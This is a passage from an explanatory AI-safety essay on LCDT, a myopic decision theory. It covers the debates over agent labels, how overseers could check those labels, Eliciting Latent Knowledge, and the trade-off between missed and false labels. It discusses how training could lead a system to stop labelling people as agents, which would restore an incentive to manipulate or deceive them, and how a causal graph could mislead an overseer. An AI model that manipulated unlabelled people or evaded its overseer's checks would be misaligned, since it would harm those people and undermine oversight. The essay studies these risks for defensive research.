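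A system might also drop the labels because they lead to absurd predictions. In the same discussion, Joe Collman gave the example of an LCDT system that can burn a kite while someone is flying it. The system can predict that the kite will be gone, but because LCDT makes it assume that its actions don't affect agents, it can't predict that the person will do anything differently. It could end up 99% sure that the kite no longer exists and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. If the system noticed this contradiction, it could resolve it by no longer treating the person as an agent.

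Hubinger accepted that the predictions would be inconsistent but did not think it would matter much, because the cut applies only when the system makes a decision, and learning happens independently. Shimi added that the system first uses its world model to build a causal graph for the task, then decides using only that graph. The graph doesn't contain the information that would show that the cut is false, so the system can't use that information while deciding.

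This answers the kite example well, but it relies heavily on the process that learns the model and builds the graph. Shimi and Hubinger's argument that LCDT is myopic covers only the choice of an action once the graph and its labels are given. They have not shown that the process supplying the graph and labels is also myopic.

That process has to use something other than LCDT, because an LCDT robot has no reason to do anything in order to learn. Suppose the robot could look through a window to see whether the door is locked before deciding whether to push. Looking is useful only because it can change the robot's next decision, and LCDT cuts the arrow from what the robot sees to that decision, so the robot has no reason to look. What happens to the labels depends on what the learning process rewards instead.

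If training rewards only accurate predictions, it doesn't favour models without agents. The labels can still go wrong in any of the ways an ontology shift allows, but training doesn't push the errors in a particular direction. If training also rewards success at the task, it favours models in which people aren't labelled as agents, because those models get more reward. This can happen without the system planning it or knowing about it, because training keeps whatever changes raise the reward.

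The same pressure can make the model less accurate. In one earlier model, the robot's words seemed to open the door directly. That mistake cancels the effect of the cut, so an LCDT robot with this model asks for help and usually gets through the door. Training based only on reward would favor this model over the correct one, even though *Person* is labeled correctly in both.

One possible repair forbids the system from acting through anything that counts as an agent at any level of description. A person who appears as muscles and nerves in one model is then still protected because another model describes them as a whole. But a process that rewards success would then favour systems that never describe the whole person at any level. A safer arrangement is to train the world model and the labeller only on prediction and human judgements, without letting the reward influence either. This reduces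 performance somewhat and rules out methods that choose variables to suit the task.

### Reducing myopia to agency

Later in 2021, Hubinger debated whether myopia is a more natural thing to ask of an AI system than obedience to humans. He argued that LCDT at least reduces the complexity of specifying myopia to that of specifying agency. LCDT's rule takes only a few lines to state, so anyone with a precise definition of an agent could add those lines and have a precise definition of one kind of myopia. Hubinger suspected that there were much simpler ways to specify myopia, in which case this would be only an upper limit on the complexity.

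This seems right as a claim about specification, but the upper limit may be very high. The definition of an agent would have to pick out the correct variables in every model the system might learn, including models that describe people as interacting parts or as a crowd. Designers who write labels by hand have only a list of variables, not such a definition, and they have to write a new list when the variables change. Even a short definition would not guarantee that training produces a system that follows it.

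In his reply, Collman questioned whether LCDT works well enough for the reduction to matter. He agreed that it removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but expected a system using it to be too broken to be useful. His main worry was about imitation, the task that Shimi and Hubinger consider most suitable for LCDT. To imitate a group of people well, the system probably has to simulate them, and the simulation may contain agents. Under LCDT, the system would then misjudge how any change to the simulation affects those agents.

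Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system simulates an expert to give the answer the real expert would give. The simulated expert's answer matches the real one with probability 0.6 if it has a short time to think and 0.9 if it has longer. The extra computation subtracts 0.05 from the system's payoff, so allowing more time is worth 0.85 instead of 0.60. But if the simulated expert has an agent label, LCDT cuts the causal link between the time allowed and the expert's answer. With an even prior over the two thinking times, the system expects a match with probability 0.75 whichever it chooses. It therefore allows less time to avoid losing the 0.05, and gets the worse result.

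In the earlier discussion, Hubinger called this a real concern. Collman doubted that building the simulation from unlabelled parts would solve it, because a test for agents is too narrow if it misses an accurate simulation of a person.

Collman also tentatively proposed a version of LCDT with numbered levels. A system at level 1 would cut the arrows into every agent's decisions except those of LCDT systems at level 2 or above. It could then safely create and adjust higher-level systems to help with the simulation, because they would follow a similar rule. This would not help with the simulated expert, who doesn't follow LCDT. It also would not stop the system from accidentally creating other agents, for instance by improving a part of the simulation until it became an agent. Collman thought that a system could not be completely indifferent to its influence on agents and also reliably avoid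 creating them.

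## Checking the labels and weighing the two kinds of error

Whoever supplies the agent labels, someone has to check that they fit the system's world model and that the model fits the world. Suppose a robot's model predicts that a receptionist would stop pressing the door release if it no longer worked. The model represents the receptionist as someone who adapts, so if the variable for the receptionist has no agent label, the labelling is wrong. If the model instead represents the receptionist's voice as a recording that plays whenever someone rings the bell, a missing label is consistent with the model, but the model itself is wrong.

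Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction with two causal models, one of the real environment and one of the system's beliefs about it. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct in the first model, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the second. They prove that truthful and honest answers coincide for a system with enough capability and information. A robot that has met the receptionist only twice doesn't have enough information, so it could honestly report that nobody is at the desk.

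When the overseer and the model disagree, the overseer may be wrong. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone streams its camera images and laser scans to a human. Both have the same data, but the human can't interpret the laser scans, so the drone may have a better idea of which objects are nearby. Similarly, if a robot labels a motorised door as an agent and the overseer sees only a door, the overseer may have missed an operator.

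### What an overseer could inspect

Shimi and Hubinger hope that a precise account of myopia would let an overseer check whether a system is myopic, and so rule out deception. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, they suggest that if someone solved the labelling problem, the overseer could inspect both the system's decision procedure and the labelled causal model it uses. They add that this check would reject any system that is myopic but doesn't follow LCDT. That mistake would waste a safe system but wouldn't let a deceptive one through.

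The check could also approve a system that it should reject, because a causal model may be hard to read. In the comments, Shimi expected a causal model to be easier to read than a neural network, since the overseer would at least know which part stands for the human. Joe Collman replied that the model might be little more than a wrapper around one opaque function that takes in data and outputs an action. The overseer would then see three nodes but not know whether the middle one represented any people.

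A readable graph can mislead too. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed recommender system whose payoff depends on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not on real clicks. In the graph, no path runs from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the payoff, and an earlier analysis concluded that the system had no incentive to change opinions. But developers usually build such a user model from past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how it influences people, but the graph would look the same whether or not it did. An overseer has to check the model's arrows and labels and also ask how the developers obtained each part of it.

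The prior that LCDT uses to replace the influence it cuts also needs checking, because two systems with the same arrows and labels can behave differently if their priors differ. Koen Holtman imagined a robot footballer that kicks better to the left, facing a goalkeeper who learns from its earlier shots. Under a prior in which the robot usually kicks left, the goalkeeper in its edited model usually dives left, and the robot may do better by kicking right. Holtman called this a form of deception and suggested an even prior, which removes the advantage of kicking right. Shimi replied that the robot would be revealing what it wants, not hiding it.

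### Experiments inside the world model

The easiest way to check a label is to run the causal test inside the system's own model. The overseer changes the model so that the door is jammed and the person knows it, then sees whether the model still predicts that the person will try the handle. The test doesn't involve a real person, and the overseer can repeat it as often as necessary. Kenton and colleagues expect their algorithms to be most practical where experiments are this easy to run, as in software simulations.

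Even if each experiment takes little effort, the total effort grows quickly with the number of variables. The basic procedure compares every ordered pair of variables under every setting of the others. The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanism variables. If each had only two settings, there would be 30 pairs and 16 settings of the other four variables, or at most 480 comparisons. With 20 ordinary variables and their mechanisms, the maximum would be about 430 trillion. Faster procedures exist, but they usually need stronger assumptions. An LCDT overseer can also skip any variable that the system's action can't affect, because there is no arrow to cut.

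These experiments test only the system's model of a person, so the overseer learns whether the labels fit the model but not whether the model is right. If the model has learned only frequencies, as in the earlier door example, the experiments will fail to identify real people as agents. If the model wrongly predicts that a vending machine would change its behaviour when its customers changed theirs, the machine will pass as an agent.

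The overseer can also remove a label and see whether the system would choose a different plan. If the plan stays the same, a mistake in that label does not affect this decision. This helps the overseer decide which labels deserve a more demanding check.

### Experiments on the real system

Checking the model requires running the same test on a real person or machine. If the model predicted no change, but the receptionist stops trying the handle of a door that is actually jammed, the model is wrong.

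Like the mouse, the person or machine has to be able to notice the change. A receptionist who doesn't know the door is jammed will keep trying it, and will look no more like an agent than a spring does. Some systems also need many rounds to adapt, and Kenton and colleagues note that the result is exact only after infinitely many.

Clear cases need few observations. If the receptionist tries a working door 90% of the time and a jammed one 10% of the time, about five trials with each door will usually reveal the difference. But if the rates are 50% and 40%, it takes nearly 400 trials with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No robot can run that many trials on every passer-by. People who realise they are in an experiment may also behave differently, and some experiments, such as disabling a fire exit, are unacceptable.

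### Reading the labels from the network

An overseer could also look for agents in the network's activations. This might reveal a person whom the network tracks but its causal graph leaves out. But the network's features don't come with names, so the overseer has to translate them into human concepts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is the best-known statement of this problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

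The main example is a vault that protects a diamond. A *predictor* forecasts what the cameras will show if the vault follows a given plan, and people choose the plan whose forecast looks best. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast looks fine, even though the predictor had to account for the picture to produce that forecast. The developers therefore train a *reporter* to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, from the predictor's internal activations. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer.

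They want a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor's activations represent. They may instead get a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the cameras would conclude. The two give the same answers in training. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator, from the previous section, is a more general version of the human simulator.

The report proposes training methods and looks for a case in which each one fails. One method penalises complicated reporters, because simulating a person's whole reasoning should be more complicated than translating. This fails if the predictor is so complicated that translating it is harder than simulating a person. Another method penalises computation, because the predictor has already computed much of what a translator needs. This fails when a fact takes so much extra work to extract that simulating a person takes less computation.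 In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC said that it had not solved the problem in the worst case with any training strategy it had thought of, but that such cases might not arise in practice.

The penalty on complexity seems especially risky for agent labels. "Label whatever talks or has a face" is a short rule that agrees with people's judgements most of the time, while recognising a person in a component-level model may take a much longer rule.

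The question put to the reporter also matters. *core assumptions of elk* quotes the report's conditions for saying that a model knows something, including that the question is unambiguously about something in the world and that the model has a feature that tracks this thing and improves its performance by doing so. "Is the diamond in the vault?" meets the first condition, but "Is this variable an agent's decision?" may not, because the answer can depend on the frame. A better question is "Would whatever controls the door act differently if opening the door achieved nothing?" Friedl and colleagues deal only with the values of variables and leave causal structure to later work, so their results don't cover this question either.

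*core assumptions of elk* also argues that the problem can be solved only if the predictor and humans share the relevant concept and find it useful for roughly the same reasons. Their reasons could differ even if both track the same thing. For example, one could follow the footballer Lionel Messi with a GPS device, which works because he moves continuously, or by reading about his matches online. Similarly, a robot might predict a colleague's movements from camera images or from a calendar, and a reporter trained on predictions from images might not find the colleague in predictions from the calendar. A predictor that works with individual atoms might have no concept of a diamond, even if the concept would be useful. A component-level model might likewise have no concept of a person.

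Later work has looked for conditions under which the translation is easier. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a linear translation, in which each human feature is a weighted sum of the network's features. People's judgements then determine the translation if the cases they understand are varied enough. To apply this to agents, suppose the network has one feature for talking and one for having a body, and the translation is:

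agent score = *a* × talking + *b* × body.

If people score 1 and furniture scores 0, we know only that *a* + *b* = 1, as in the earlier example of splintering. If we also label an automated assistant that talks but has no body, we can get *a* from its label, and then *b*. This works only if whoever labels the assistant judges it correctly. If a revision adds a third feature, we need another labelled example.

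*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good each one is, and asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. For agent labels, some evaluators might see a short video, others might watch the building for a day, and others might also have its access logs. Ideally, the model would extrapolate from these to an evaluator who knows everything relevant. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result still seems to apply, because a model that answered as if for the best evaluators it had seen could fit the training data equally well.

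Friedl and colleagues suggest testing such methods on models that developers have deliberately given hidden knowledge. Developers could train a model in a simulated building where some doors have hidden operators, and see whether the reporter finds the operators.

### What to repeat after a revision

A revised model makes some of these results out of date but not others:

| Check | When to repeat it |
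|---|---|
| Experiment inside the world model | After any change to the variables, the arrows or the rules for how people and machines respond |
| Experiment on the real system | When the real system changes, or when the new model separates things that the experiment treated as one |
| Reading from the network | After any further training, with a new translation if the old one fails on known examples |

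Results from experiments on real people stay valid longest because they describe the people, not the model. If an experiment showed that a supplier changes its prices when its customers change, that result still holds after the purchasing system starts to model the supplier's staff separately. But it doesn't show whether the clerk who schedules deliveries adapts, so that requires a new experiment. Old probes may still work after ordinary retraining, as Tsatsos found for harmful requests, but a designer can't count on this after the system gets new sensors.

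### Missed agents and false labels

None of these checks is certain, so designers also have to decide what to do when they are unsure. If they leave an agent unlabelled, the system regains its incentive to manipulate that agent. If they label something that isn't an agent, the system loses a useful way to influence the world.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a missed agent costs 100 and a false label costs 5. Let *p* be the probability that a variable is an agent's decision. Leaving it unlabelled has an expected cost of 100*p*, and labelling it has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*). Labelling is better when

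100*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 5/105, which is about 4.8%.

There is a case for penalizing missed agents more heavily than false labels, because a missed agent can take longer to notice. If a door is wrongly labeled as an agent, the error tends to show up quickly because the robot stops trying to open it, whereas a missed person may go unnoticed until the system finds a plan that depends on deceiving them.

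This threshold would give some protection when the system gets better at predicting people mechanically. In the earlier example comparing agents with devices, a better mechanical model reduced the probability that a person was an agent from 90% to about 8%. The person would still keep the label at 8%, but would have lost it if the mechanical model had improved by a factor of more than 180 instead of 100.

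Splitting an agent into several variables can also push each one below the threshold. Suppose a revised model replaces *Person* with *Perception*, *Valuation* and *Movement*, and the designers think there is a 12% chance that one of the three is an agent's decision. If they divide this equally, each variable gets 4%, which is too low for a label. They should instead apply the threshold to the whole path from the system's action to its payoff, and label at least one variable on it. One label is enough to block a path, as the flattery example showed.

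We can use the same numbers to calculate how much a check is worth. If *p* is 20%, the designers label the variable, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4. A perfect check would remove that loss, so a check is worth up to 4. If *p* is 1%, they don't label the variable, and a check is worth up to 1. A check is worth most at the threshold, up to about 4.8. Slow experiments on real people therefore make most sense for variables that are near the threshold and would change the system's plan.

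The loss from a false label can be much larger than 5. Suppose a cleaning robot labels a smoke alarm as an agent. LCDT then cuts the arrow from the robot's steam to the alarm, so the robot plans as if the steam could not set off the alarm. It may cause the building to be evacuated just to dry a floor slightly faster. If the loss from such a mistake is 50, the threshold rises to 50/150, or about 33%. Correct labels have a similar drawback. In the discussion of LCDT, Collman objected that the system would accept arbitrarily bad effects on people for a tiny gain, as long as those effects came about through the people's own decisions.

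### How far caution can go

Labelling more things as agents may not always make a system safer, despite what the threshold might suggest. Collman's kite example from the previous section suggests that LCDT has trouble even when only people have labels. An LCDT system can either remark on the weather or burn a kite that someone is flying. The person can move the kite left, move it right, or gesture angrily. If the system's prior probability of burning the kite is 0.1, it assigns probability 0.9 to the person having all three options and 0.1 to the person having only the angry one.

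LCDT doesn't let the system's action change these probabilities, so the system can burn the kite and still be 90% sure that the person can fly it. Collman accepted that a system could consistently assume that people ignore what it does, since that is only a strange belief about how they think. But it can't consistently assume that they still have options it has just destroyed.

Nearly everything a system does changes what someone can do later, if only slightly. Collman argued that a system that believes it influences no agent must therefore believe it influences nothing, or its model is inconsistent. It would have to conclude, for example, that burning the kite leaves it intact.

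Hubinger accepted the inconsistency because it arises only at decision time, and asked what harm it would do, given that an LCDT system could still imitate people without deceiving anyone. Shimi agreed that LCDT couldn't draw sensible conclusions about an action that changes someone's options, but thought useful systems wouldn't need to. In their view, LCDT should produce systems that have no reason to change anyone's options.

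Holtman doubted that "inconsistent" was the right word, because a causal model always computes some result, even after LCDT has edited it. It might predict that the person makes all the right gestures to move the kite left, perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. The score for burning the kite might be nonsense, because the edited model can apply its rules in situations unlike any it learned from. Holtman called this garbage in, garbage out, but he thought the right kind of garbage could remove a dangerous incentive and leave a system that does its job fairly well.

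Collman agreed that the edited model makes sense on its own terms, but said he was also worried about the quality of its outputs. Two graphs that describe the same facts before LCDT makes its cut can lead to different outputs afterward. The system expects the kite to be gone if the original graph makes the kite's survival depend on whether the system burns it, but expects the kite to survive if the graph makes its survival depend on whether the person can still fly it.

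The same is true of a system that could delete itself to free up memory. If an arrow runs straight from the deletion to the available memory, deletion looks useful. If the path goes through the memory used by the system's future self, LCDT cuts it, and deletion looks pointless. So a revision that only redraws such a path can change what the system does even if every label is still correct, and an overseer who checks only the labels would miss the change.

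Collman also suggested removing the inconsistency by adding a variable for what each person will be able to do, treating that variable as part of the person, and routing the effects of the system's actions through it. The system's predictions are then consistent, but it predicts that most of its actions will achieve almost nothing. For example, a parcel left in a corridor changes where people can walk, so a delivery robot designed this way would predict that its parcels will never arrive.
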